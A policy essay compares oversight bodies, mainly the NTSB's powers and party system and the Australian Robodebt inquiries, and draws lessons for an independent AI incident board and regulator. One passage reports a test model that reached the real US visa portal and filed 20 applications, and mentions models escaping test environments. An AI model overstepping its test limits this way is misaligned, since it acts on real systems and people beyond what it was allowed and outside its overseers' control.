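Three members make a quorum. A majority can meet in private to discuss a case, as long as they take no vote and at least one member from each party attends.

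### What the board can demand

The board can summon witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the country. If someone refuses, the board has to sue in federal court, and anyone who then disobeys the court's order can be punished for contempt.

The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section lets the board's investigators enter the scene of an accident and inspect any related record. The board alone decides who tests the wreckage, how they test it, and who may watch, so a manufacturer cannot insist on running the tests itself. In 2024 Congress also let the board require design data from manufacturers and their suppliers for its own simulations of an accident. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission similar technical access.

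The penalties are uneven. Under the U.S. Code, someone who knowingly conceals part of a crashed aircraft faces up to ten years in prison. The fine for breaking the rules on preserving aircraft wreckage is at most $1,000 a day, a negligible sum for a large manufacturer. The section on penalties does not cover subpoenas or demands for design data, so a company that delays handing over documents risks little until a court gets involved.

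People suing for damages may not use any part of a board report as evidence. Without this ban, companies might fight every finding as if it were a verdict, and board members might word their conclusions with a jury in mind. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court struck out a board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2014) limits the ban to reports containing the board's own conclusions, such as the probable cause. Victims can often use investigators' factual reports, which are a separate category. The ban also applies only to damages suits, so it does not stop a regulator from using a report to justify a fine.

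### The party system

The NTSB has a few hundred employees to cover aircraft, trains, ships, pipelines and roads, and they cannot know every engine and signalling system in detail. It therefore invites organisations whose products, staff or activities were involved in an accident to join the investigation as "parties" and lend it technical experts. The parties usually include the manufacturer, the operator and the unions, and the FAA takes part in every aviation case.

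The experts work in groups under the board's investigators and help them collect facts. Parties can propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party. DeLeeuw coordinated American Airlines' side of investigations for more than a decade before he joined the board, according to Ryan in *Senate Panel Advances DeLeeuw for NTSB Seat*.

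One benefit is speed, because a manufacturer's engineers can usually identify a broken part faster than anyone else, and the company can fix a defect without waiting for the final report. The board counted 356 "safety actions", or changes that followed an investigation without a formal recommendation, in 2025. For example, after a ship's crane dropped part of a wind turbine in Houston, the ship's operator decided to replace its crane wires every five years, twice as often as the rules required.

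A manufacturer that takes part in an investigation has a conflict of interest. It may face lawsuits over the same accident, so it has reason to draw attention to the pilots or the airline. Including parties with competing interests helps, since a pilots' union will notice if Boeing's engineers blame the crew too readily. But victims' families cannot take part, and they learn the facts later than the companies they may want to sue.

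The board can exclude a party that breaks its rules. In 2018, it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal California crash involving the company's driver-assistance system because Tesla had published information about the crash. Exclusion is an awkward punishment because investigators lose the people who understand the system best.

### The missing door-plug records

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled the space for an exit that the airline did not need. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. Investigators soon suspected that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing.

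Investigators wanted to know who had opened the door plug at Boeing's factory in September 2023, and what the paperwork recorded. Two months after the accident, Homendy told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not given the board the names of the 25 people on the team that handled doors. Boeing supplied the names soon after this public complaint.

The other evidence was missing, so a subpoena would not have helped. Boeing could not find a record of the plug's removal, apparently because nobody had made one, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage from that day. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of audio, and nobody switched it off in time to preserve the recording of the accident. But Boeing employees had exchanged a photograph of the refitted plug, which showed no bolts in the three visible positions.

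In June 2024 Boeing discussed the investigation with journalists, and the board responded by cutting off the company's access to investigative information. Boeing remained a party, but the board subpoenaed it to appear at a hearing in August and did not let it question the other participants.

The board finished its investigation in June 2025, more than 17 months after the accident. It concluded that the bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at the company. It also criticised the FAA's supervision of Boeing. It recommended that Boeing finish a safer design for the plug and fit it to existing aircraft, and that the FAA improve its audits and have an independent panel review Boeing's safety culture.

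By then the FAA had long since made the urgent decisions. It grounded the affected aircraft the day after the accident and later that month stopped Boeing from increasing production of the 737 MAX. In May 2024 Congress required voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound, which the board had recommended since 2018. The board could take its time investigating the cause because a regulator with binding powers had already dealt with the immediate danger.

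### How often people follow its recommendations

The U.S. Code requires the transport secretary to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and include a timetable or the reasons for refusing. The answers are free to read online. The secretary also reports to Congress every year on recommendations about airlines that the department has refused or not yet carried out, and must explain missed deadlines. Companies have no such duty, but in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* the NTSB asks them to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent.

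The board's usual measure of success is that recipients have implemented 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. The share depends a good deal on what one counts:

| Recommendations counted | Implemented |
|---|---|
| All closed since 1967 | 82% |
| All issued since 1967, treating open ones as failures | About 68% |
| Closed in 2025, annual report | 113 of 125 (90%) |
| Closed in 2025, board's website | 67 of 76 (88%) |
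| Aviation only, closed in 2025 | 17 of 25 (68%) |

The second row is a rough calculation and much too harsh, since many open recommendations are recent. The 2025 rows leave out recommendations the board closed for other reasons, such as replacing them with new ones. The board also accepts alternative solutions, so a recipient can satisfy a recommendation without doing exactly what it proposed.

The annual report and the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* web page give different totals for 2025, though the two shares are close. Both say they count a closed recommendation once for each recipient, but the web page may count each recommendation only once. That would make a big difference to the total that year, when the board sent the same urgent recommendation to 30 bridge owners after a container ship destroyed a bridge in Baltimore.

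Closing a recommendation usually takes several years. In September 2022, a seaplane crashed near Seattle, killing all ten people on board, because a small lock ring was missing from the tail controls. The board closed three recommendations to the Canadian manufacturer in April 2026, after the company rewrote its maintenance manual to require mechanics to fit a new ring every time. The board had persuaded a foreign company to act, though new instructions are fairly cheap to issue.

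Recommendations that require expensive equipment can take much longer to be adopted. Since 2008 the board has recommended that aircraft carry a system called ADS-B In, which shows pilots where nearby traffic is. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board made 50 recommendations a year later, and Homendy called a House bill to carry them out "watered-down", according to WTOP's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). The bill exempted business jets and small planes in some airspace. A stronger Senate bill had just failed in the House by one vote.

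Six months later, Homendy said the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the serious gaps, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026). The NTSB credited Congress with "significant, historic steps", but legislators left for their August break without agreeing on a final bill.

The FAA, which receives most of the aviation recommendations, has a mixed record of acting on them. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of data and found that the board had marked nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the FAA as unacceptably handled or superseded. That figure overstates refusals, because a newer recommendation can supersede an older one that the FAA never refused. Some refusals are also probably reasonable, since the FAA has to weigh the costs of a new rule against its benefits, while the board can recommend whatever would make travel safer.

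Comparing the NTSB's 82 percent with the three of 109 Public Protector reports that South African state organs had fully implemented does not show that advice works better than orders. The South African figure includes unfinished cases, but the NTSB's excludes them, so a recommendation that a regulator ignores for 15 years does not lower the NTSB's score until the board gives up on it. The two bodies also ask for different things. The NTSB mostly asks safety agencies and manufacturers to improve something they are already responsible for, after an accident that embarrassed them, while the Public Protector's binding remedies may require state organs to repay money or discipline their own officials.

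### Two firings and a bare quorum

NTSB members have the usual protection against removal without cause. Trump nonetheless fired Alvin Brown, a Democrat, without cause in May 2025. In March 2026 he fired Todd Inman, who had worked in the transport department during Trump's first term. The White House cited reports of drinking on the job, harassment of staff, misuse of government resources and missed meetings. Inman denied the allegations and called the firing "a political hit job", according to CBS News' *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House*.

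Brown sued, arguing that Trump had broken the removal law and had also fired him because he is Black. The New Republic's *Trump Sued for Firing Most of the Black Officials in Government* reported his lawyers' claim that Trump had fired 75 percent of the Black officials at independent agencies. Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed the case on 31 October 2026, holding that the statistics did not account for other explanations, such as the officials' politics or which president had appointed them.

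Her ruling on the removal law matters more for designing similar bodies. According to *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, she accepted that Trump had violated the statute but held that it could not restrain him after *Trump v. Slaughter*. She reasoned that the board's members exercise executive power when they investigate accidents, coordinate disaster responses, assist law enforcement and issue binding regulations. Since the NTSB is a well-known investigative agency, the possible exception for bodies that only investigate now looks narrower.

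Michael Graham, the vice chairman, retired on 2 October, less than five months after the Senate had confirmed him for another term. His departure left the board with three members, the minimum for a quorum, as AVweb's *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* had noted in August. One more resignation or firing would stop the board from adopting reports on major accidents. Staff might still be able to issue routine reports, though someone could challenge their authority to do so.

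### Copying the board for AI

Companies largely investigate their own AI accidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department did not process any of the applications. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, but a less forthcoming company might have kept quiet.

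Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, has proposed an independent Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board would have five members, subpoena power and no regulatory role, and would have to publish its findings. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* adds that it could investigate incidents in which models escape a test environment and reach live systems on the internet. It would also run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* on another proposal, which has support from both parties.

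Markey's board would focus on cyber incidents that affect federal civilian systems or critical infrastructure. The visa applications might qualify. A chatbot that encouraged a user to commit suicide probably would not, although that is closer to what most people mean by an accident.

The main objection to copying the NTSB is that AI has neither an agreed definition of an accident nor an equivalent of the flight recorder. The NTSB's statute lists what it investigates, such as a railway accident with a death or substantial property damage. An AI system can do harm without any comparable event, for example by wrongly rejecting thousands of job applicants over several years. Even a single incident can be hard to classify. The visa applications hurt nobody, but a model that ignores the limits of a test could do something much worse next time.

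The rules for reporting incidents are still at an early stage. After Anthropic's disclosure, a White House task force said developers must report incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

Obtaining evidence is the harder problem, because investigators would need the exact version of the model, the instructions it received and a log of its actions on other systems to reconstruct what it did. A developer may delete such logs to save money or protect its customers' privacy, and someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers may never have kept any. AI investigators would have one advantage over aviation investigators, because they could run the same model again in the same circumstances if the developer had saved the model. Its behaviour might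 differ between runs, but repeated runs would show how often the problem occurs.

Aviation did not start with good records either, and the door-plug case shows that records can still be missing. These gaps are a reason to require logs and incident reports as well as set up a board, since a board cannot subpoena a log that nobody kept. The NTSB can also rely on the FAA to turn its recommendations into binding rules. The United States has no equivalent regulator for AI, so an AI board would have to send many of its recommendations to Congress or to the companies it had just investigated.

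A new AI board could write some of the reporting rules itself. The NTSB decides who must report accidents and certain lesser incidents, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 49*, a summary of the transport statutes. However, Friedrich cited the NTSB's power to issue binding regulations as one reason for letting the president fire its members. An AI board with the same power would get better evidence, but its members would find it harder to argue that the president cannot remove them.

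## The Australian inquiries into Robodebt

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt, an automated welfare system, in 2017. The most important document existed, unlike Boeing's door-plug record, and the Ombudsman's office had the legal power to demand it. The office asked informally instead, and officials left the document out of their first reply. Five years later, a royal commission used similar powers hundreds of times and established what had happened.

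### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. The department took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that their reports were correct, which could mean finding payslips from as far back as 2010. The department demanded repayment from anyone who did not.

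An average matches someone's real income only if they earn the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

| Each fortnight on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
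|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayments add up to A$5,850, though she owes nothing.

*Fearful and forceless* (Jones) reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

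### The Ombudsman's powers in 2017

By the end of 2016 the scheme had attracted a lot of public criticism, including suggestions that it was illegal. In January 2017 the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, opened an investigation on his own initiative. The Ombudsman examines how federal agencies treat the public and, like the NTSB, can only recommend changes.

The office has strong inquiry powers and can demand information and documents by formal notice. The Ombudsman Act, as published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), also lets it examine witnesses, enter premises and make special reports to Parliament. In 2017 it could have tried to bring a legal question before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions.

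The investigators relied on requests. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues*, a committee report on a later reform, quotes the royal commission's explanation that a department faced no penalty for ignoring a request. In an email on 22 February 2017, a government lawyer told colleagues that the Ombudsman had made only an informal request, and that a formal notice would leave very few grounds for withholding anything. The email appears in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

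### What the departments withheld

A second ministry, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law. In December 2014 its lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A February 2015 briefing to the minister said the scheme would need a change in the law, but the proposal sent to a cabinet committee in March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had deliberately misled Social Services by telling its staff that the scheme would not involve averaging.

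The royal commission found that Social Services officials did not mention the 2014 advice when they met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017. The same day, one of the officials telephoned a department lawyer, who later testified that the caller wanted a way to justify averaging legally. Eight days later, the lawyer advised that averaging was lawful as a last resort. She stressed that this was general advice, given without details of the information the department was using or the period it covered. The royal commission concluded that the advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

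Human Services tried to influence the Ombudsman's report. On 30 January the investigators sent the department an outline for comment. One official saw an opportunity to "effectively co-write the report", because the investigators were short of time and could copy and paste the department's wording. Another wanted to remove problem areas, particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness, and objected to words like "improve" because they implied that something was wrong. Letting an agency correct errors in a draft is normal and fair, but investigators need their own evidence to judge whether the changes it requests are justified.

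On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice on averaging, past or present. A policy official argued that the request covered only averaging as a last resort, and that the 2014 advice was therefore irrelevant. Two lawyers disagreed but left the decision to the policy staff, who then drafted a reply enclosing both the 2014 and 2017 advice. On 23 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, approved a version that enclosed only the 2017 advice.

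The investigators noticed the gap because Human Services had already given them the 2015 briefing. The next day they asked again, for the advice mentioned in the briefing and any related notes and emails. On 1 March Social Services sent the 2014 advice, but said Human Services had since changed its proposal to deal with the legal concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson knew this explanation was misleading, and that she had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, in both replies. The royal commission found that the department had also withheld the instructions given to the lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that their advice was about essentially the same scheme.

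### A report that did not settle the legal question

The Ombudsman's office published its findings in April in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). It criticised the system's usability and transparency and the department's planning and communication (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system*, 2017). But the office also said it was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. By that standard, even the A$5,850 debt in the example is accurate, because the department has only the annual total.

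A draft of the report included questions about whether the scheme was legal, but the final version omitted them. In March 2023 The New Daily reported Glenn's testimony that his staff had doubted the department's legal advice, and that he should have referred the matter to the tribunal. Missing evidence explains only part of the failure, because his office had the 2014 advice, the ministerial briefing and its own doubts nearly six weeks before it published the report. It could have sent a formal notice for the remaining records, questioned officials under oath or reported that the legal question was unresolved.

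On 8 March 2017 a member of the tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled that an average of a welfare recipient's income did not prove that they owed a debt. Human Services accepted the result in that case without appealing, but kept averaging other people's incomes. By mid-April its staff were compiling a list of ten tribunal decisions that had set aside debts from the automated system.

Human Services had paused the system in January to make improvements, and resumed it after the Ombudsman's report. The government used the report to defend the scheme. The department accepted all eight of the Ombudsman's recommendations, and in April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" in carrying them out. The high implementation rate meant little, because carrying out the recommendations had not stopped the averaging.

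In September 2019 the solicitor-general, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government then stopped relying on averages alone, cancelled the debts based on them and promised repayments.

### The royal commission

A royal commission is a temporary inquiry that only the government can appoint. The Labor Party promised one on Robodebt in opposition and set it up in August 2022, after winning power, according to IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the inquiry, which cost A$33.6 million and reported in July 2023.

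The royal commission could compel documents and make witnesses testify under oath. It issued 200 notices for information and 180 for documents, received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Anyone could watch the hearings online.

The inquiry obtained evidence that the Ombudsman had never seen, including the departments' internal emails about how to answer his office. The lawyer who wrote the 2017 advice could describe the telephone call that led to it. The inquiry also examined the Ombudsman's own drafts, which his office's investigations would not have exposed.

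The Canberra Times reported that Holmes concluded the 2017 investigation "did more harm than good" because it helped the scheme's supporters deflect criticism. She found that Glenn's failure to get the legal question resolved should not have stopped him from publishing the draft text about it. Her criticism is harsh on an office that officials had misled, but it is hard to dispute, since readers of the final report could not tell that the investigators had doubts.

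Holmes had an easier task than the Ombudsman in one respect, because by 2022 the solicitor-general had given his advice and the government had ended the scheme and agreed to repay people. The Ombudsman had to question the legality of a programme that ministers were still defending. But his investigation, unlike the royal commission, came early enough to prevent many of the debts.

The royal commission could not order changes either. Two of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) dealt directly with automated decisions. The commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services, and that agencies that automate decisions explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that the government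 consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

Other recommendations were that agency heads and their staff should have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help an Ombudsman investigation, and that the Ombudsman should have wider access to records and keep a log of contacts with the agency. An agency's legal division should also oversee its replies to investigations that the Ombudsman opens on his own initiative. In 2017 the lawyers correctly said the request covered both pieces of advice, but the policy staff made the decision.

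### The duty to assist becomes law

According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*, Parliament passed the duty to assist and the wider access to records, and both took effect on 15 February 2025. The amended Ombudsman Act also provides for remote access to documents. A year later the prime minister's department told the anti-corruption body that the government had carried out all the recommendations about the Ombudsman.

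Paul Fletcher, an opposition legislator, told parliament he understood that agency heads already helped the Ombudsman in practice (Fletcher 2024), but the events of February 2017 are good evidence that they did not always do so. An official with a duty to use their best endeavours to help would find it harder to justify reading a request as narrowly as possible. The duty adds less protection against deliberate deception, because knowingly giving false information to an investigator could already be a crime.

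The law makes it easier for the Ombudsman to obtain evidence, but a future Ombudsman could still decide not to send a formal notice, or not to publish an awkward conclusion. Dreyfus was therefore too optimistic when, as attorney-general, he presented the law in *Action to stop Robodebt happening again* as helping to ensure that such a scheme could never happen again.

### Corruption findings without prosecutions

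In a sealed chapter of her report, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which had opened that month. They included Wilson, Withnell and Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister. In 2024 the NACC decided not to investigate, reasoning that the royal commission had fully explored their conduct and that an investigation was unlikely to find significant new evidence (IDM, *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*).

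The decision led to complaints. The NACC's inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and recommended that someone else reconsider the referrals. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, decided that an investigation would be in the public interest. A deputy commissioner then questioned the six and 33 other witnesses in private over 35 sitting days.

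In its March 2026 report, the NACC found serious corrupt conduct by Wilson and Withnell and cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because it thought the admissible evidence would not prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Both had made important admissions in the NACC's hearings, but the law bars prosecutors from using that testimony against them. Their evidence to the royal commission would have been admissible but was not enough by itself.

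The NACC had therefore been wrong to expect little new evidence. The protection may have made the witnesses more candid, which helped to establish the facts but made it harder to punish anyone. A law that compels testimony has to specify how others may use that testimony, much as American law limits the use of the NTSB's conclusions in lawsuits.

### No new regulator for automated decisions

The government has been much slower to act on automated decisions. It finished a public consultation in January 2025, but by November 2026 the Attorney-General's Department had not announced when it would publish a draft framework, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. In 2024 IDM reported that the government had not set up the body the royal commission had proposed for monitoring and auditing such decisions.

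In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), independent legislator Kate Chaney called for stronger regulation. In September she introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when a decision was automated, explain its basis and guarantee a right to request a review. The House of Representatives was still considering it in November. A right to review would help individuals, but an agency can lose such cases and keep using the same method on everyone else, as Human Services did in 2017.

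In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, was still calling for compulsory audits, a public register and an independent body with the power to inspect and investigate automated systems. Its report cited a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. According to Tin Tức, the tool often underestimated what people needed, and assessors were not allowed to correct it.

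For now, the Commonwealth Ombudsman does some of this work. Its *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines another automated welfare system, including whether the software matches the intent of the legislation. The office failed to settle that kind of question in 2017, and it can still only recommend changes.

### Which advantages a statute can supply

The Ombudsman already had powers of compulsion in 2017, so a statute that influences when investigators use such powers would help more than one that only grants them. For example, a law could make formal notices the default in investigations of possible illegality, or require the final report to explain why the investigator did not send any. However, notices can slow down a cooperative agency and encourage it to answer only the exact question. The duty to assist should reduce that problem. A law could also require investigators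 to report any serious doubt about legality, even if they cannot resolve it.

A statute can also determine whether hearings are public. The NACC can hold a public hearing only if the circumstances are exceptional and it is in the public interest. It feared that public hearings would unfairly damage reputations and prejudice later trials. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* replies that courts have convicted prominent politicians who had first testified in public before New South Wales's anti-corruption commission. Public hearings are not always necessary to get people to talk, since the NACC obtained its admissions in private, but they let victims and journalists hear the evidence and judge whether the investigators' conclusions are reasonable.

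Funding is harder to guarantee. The royal commission had nearly a year and tens of millions of dollars, while the Ombudsman's investigation took about three months and its staff were visibly short of time. A statute could give an investigator extra funds for a major case, but later governments can usually change the law or cut the rest of the office's budget.

The ministers who had defended Robodebt had little reason to appoint a royal commission into it, while the government that replaced them had promised one. A law cannot ensure a change of government, but it could let a minority of legislators demand an inquiry with the powers of a royal commission. A permanent investigator can also start an inquiry without a minister's permission, as the Ombudsman did in 2017.

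## How the cases compare and what carries over to frontier AI

Australia's Ombudsman and its royal commission on Robodebt had similar inquiry powers and got very different results. The table compares them with seven bodies from four other countries.

| Body | Membership rule | Power over state organs | Inquiry powers | Observed failure | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | At most three of five from one party | Little; mainly supervises companies | Can investigate companies | President fired both opposition members | Opposition seats went to real opponents while presidents filled them |
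| Federal Election Commission (US) | At most three of six from one party; four votes to act | Little; supervises campaigns | Needs four votes to open an investigation | No quorum since 2025 | Closed 180 cases in its last year with a quorum |
| Communications Commission (South Korea) | President chose two, Assembly three | Helped choose the heads of public broadcasters | Played little part in the disputes | Courts annulled most contested decisions by two members | Its successor cleared 23 delayed items at its first full meeting |
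| Public Protector (South Africa) | One person; removal needs a two-thirds vote | Binding remedies | Can summon witnesses and enter premises | Three of 109 reports fully implemented by March 2023 | Made a president repay public money |
| Human Rights Commission (South Africa) | Constitution guarantees independence | Recommendations | Can summon witnesses and enter premises | No order to restore water after nearly ten years | Won a ruling on talks and information |
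| Air quality commission (India) | Seats for five governments, experts and interest groups | Binding on states, but must obey the central government | Entry, search and seizure | No prosecutions in its first three years | Issued 95 directions; stubble fires fell |
| National Transportation Safety Board (US) | At most three of five from one party; at least three technical seats | Recommendations; transport secretary must reply | Subpoenas, testimony and testing | Slow uptake of expensive equipment | Recipients implemented 82 percent of closed recommendations |
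| Commonwealth Ombudsman (Australia) | One person | Recommendations | Formal notices, which it did not use in 2017 | Robodebt continued | Department accepted all eight recommendations |
| Robodebt royal commission (Australia) | Government appointed the commissioner | Recommendations | Compelled documents and sworn testimony | Came after most of the harm | Established what officials had withheld |

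Quotas limited who could sit on these boards but did not ensure that the seats were filled, and vacancies did more damage than biased members. State organs had to obey only the bodies whose binding powers were clear in law, and even then they often did nothing unless somebody kept checking. Advice worked best when another regulator could turn it into a rule. Investigators did not always use their powers, and they could not recover records that nobody had kept. Protection from removal lasted only as long as the courts upheld it and the legislature did not abolish the body.

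Nine bodies are too few to show how common any of these outcomes is. Prabhakar and colleagues say the same about their comparison of eight AI policies, because they picked the governments for variety and not as a representative sample. These nine are also a biased sample, since most of them are well documented because somebody sued them or a court or parliament criticised them. A regulator that fills its seats on time and is obeyed generates few court judgments. The countries also have different courts, budgets and party systems, so no difference between two rows has a single clear cause. The patterns are therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as predictions.

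### Who could sit on an AI regulator

An AI regulator needs people who can judge whether a company's tests of its own model are meaningful. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that few people can do this, and that many of them work for frontier companies or for evaluators those companies hire. Company staff and these evaluators share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. This could produce a "monoculture" in which everybody overlooks the same things.

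METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, is about as independent as any current evaluator. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though they do give it access and free use of their models. METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million in six months. The companies therefore cannot threaten its budget, but it could do much less without their cooperation. People also move between METR and the companies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a well-known METR paper, lists Anthropic as the employer of one contributor, who did the work at METR.

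The simplest safeguard is against financial conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to step aside if they or their immediate family own shares in the company under evaluation. That works for someone who tests one product, but it works badly for a regulator's board. A rule about incident reporting, for example, affects every developer, so a member with shares in one of them would have to miss some of the board's most important votes. It would be better to make members sell their shares in AI developers.

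Selling can be difficult for an engineer whose savings are in the shares of a private company. Anthropic, for example, was still preparing to list its shares in November 2026. A statute could let a member in this position wait to sell until the first date they can, and keep them out of decisions that affect the company until then. A blind trust that held shares in only one company would not help much, because the member would know what was in it.

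Cooling-off periods are meant to address old loyalties and hopes of a future job, which selling shares does not. A waiting period before appointment keeps recent employees off the board, but their knowledge can quickly go out of date while they wait. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that lawmakers had defined which models to regulate before "reasoning" models appeared, and many of their definitions failed to cover these models even though the models were plainly at the frontier. Somebody who left a laboratory two years ago could make the same kind of mistake. In South Korea, a rule against recent industry ties also gave the government a reason to leave an opposition seat empty.

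A waiting period after a member leaves the board does not have this drawback. But it makes recruitment harder, because there are few frontier developers and a specialist may have nowhere else to work, so the regulator should probably pay former members while they wait. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies have also discussed barring evaluators who work inside one laboratory from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets.

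A cap allows some members to have industry ties but limits how many. It seems the best of these rules for frontier AI because it keeps some recent knowledge on the board, but its effect depends heavily on what counts as a tie. In November OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as one of its outside assessors. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, The Information had reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire's motives, but a cap that counted only former employees of frontier developers would miss someone who had nearly become rich by selling a company to one. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid evaluators to sell advice to the companies they evaluate, much as American law bars financial auditors from selling many services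 to their clients.

None of these rules covers beliefs. Two people who own no shares can still disagree about whether AI might cause a catastrophe, and each will look for different evidence. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have such views and ask only that the views not decide the result in advance. They concede that nobody yet knows how to measure this kind of conflict. Reserving a seat or two for people who have investigated failures in medicine or aviation might help, because they are less likely to belong to the same circle as the other members.

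Under Ball's proposal, the government would not have to recruit most of these experts itself. It would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers, and developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies could probably pay better than a ministry and change their methods faster. However, a company that can choose its supervisor has a reason to choose a lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this, but Kalkar and colleagues point to the 2008 financial crisis. Before it, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and went elsewhere if they did not like the rating. Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay into a fund whose administrator assigns the evaluators. The people who decide which evaluators qualify would still need conflict-of-interest rules too.

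### An example with seven seats

Suppose a law creates a board of seven members with a quorum of five. At least four members must have experience testing AI systems. At most two may have worked for a frontier developer, or taken money from one, in the past three years. No member may own shares in a frontier developer.

At least two of the four technical members must then come from outside the industry. If 20 suitable experts are willing to serve and 15 of them have recent industry ties, that leaves five candidates for those two seats. Five is enough to start with, but finding replacements could become difficult when terms end or people resign.

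Conflicts of interest in particular cases are a more immediate problem. If both industry-linked members came from the same developer, they would have to sit out a case against it, leaving five members, exactly the quorum. If a third member were married to one of the developer's employees, the board could not hear the case. Allowing only one former employee or contractor of each developer on the board would leave five members even then.

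Vacancies would give the two industry-linked members more influence. The table covers the case in which these two vote together and any empty seats are among the others.

| Members in office | If a majority of those in office decides | If a decision always needs four votes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or six | The two need two allies to win and cannot block a decision alone | The same |
| Five | They need only one ally to win | They need two allies to win, but can block a decision alone |

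With five members in office, either of the two could also prevent a meeting by staying away. So a cap that looks safe on a full board can fail if the government is slow to fill two seats. One remedy is to let the highest-ranked candidate on an independent selection panel's reserve list temporarily fill any seat left empty for 60 days. This would be hard to do in the United States for a body with enforcement powers, because the Constitution restricts who may appoint the members.

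### Which state organs the regulator would have to direct

*Who Can Say No?* points out that governments regulate AI companies they also depend on for their own operations and sometimes for investment or taxes. Two American disputes in 2026 show how awkward this combination can be.

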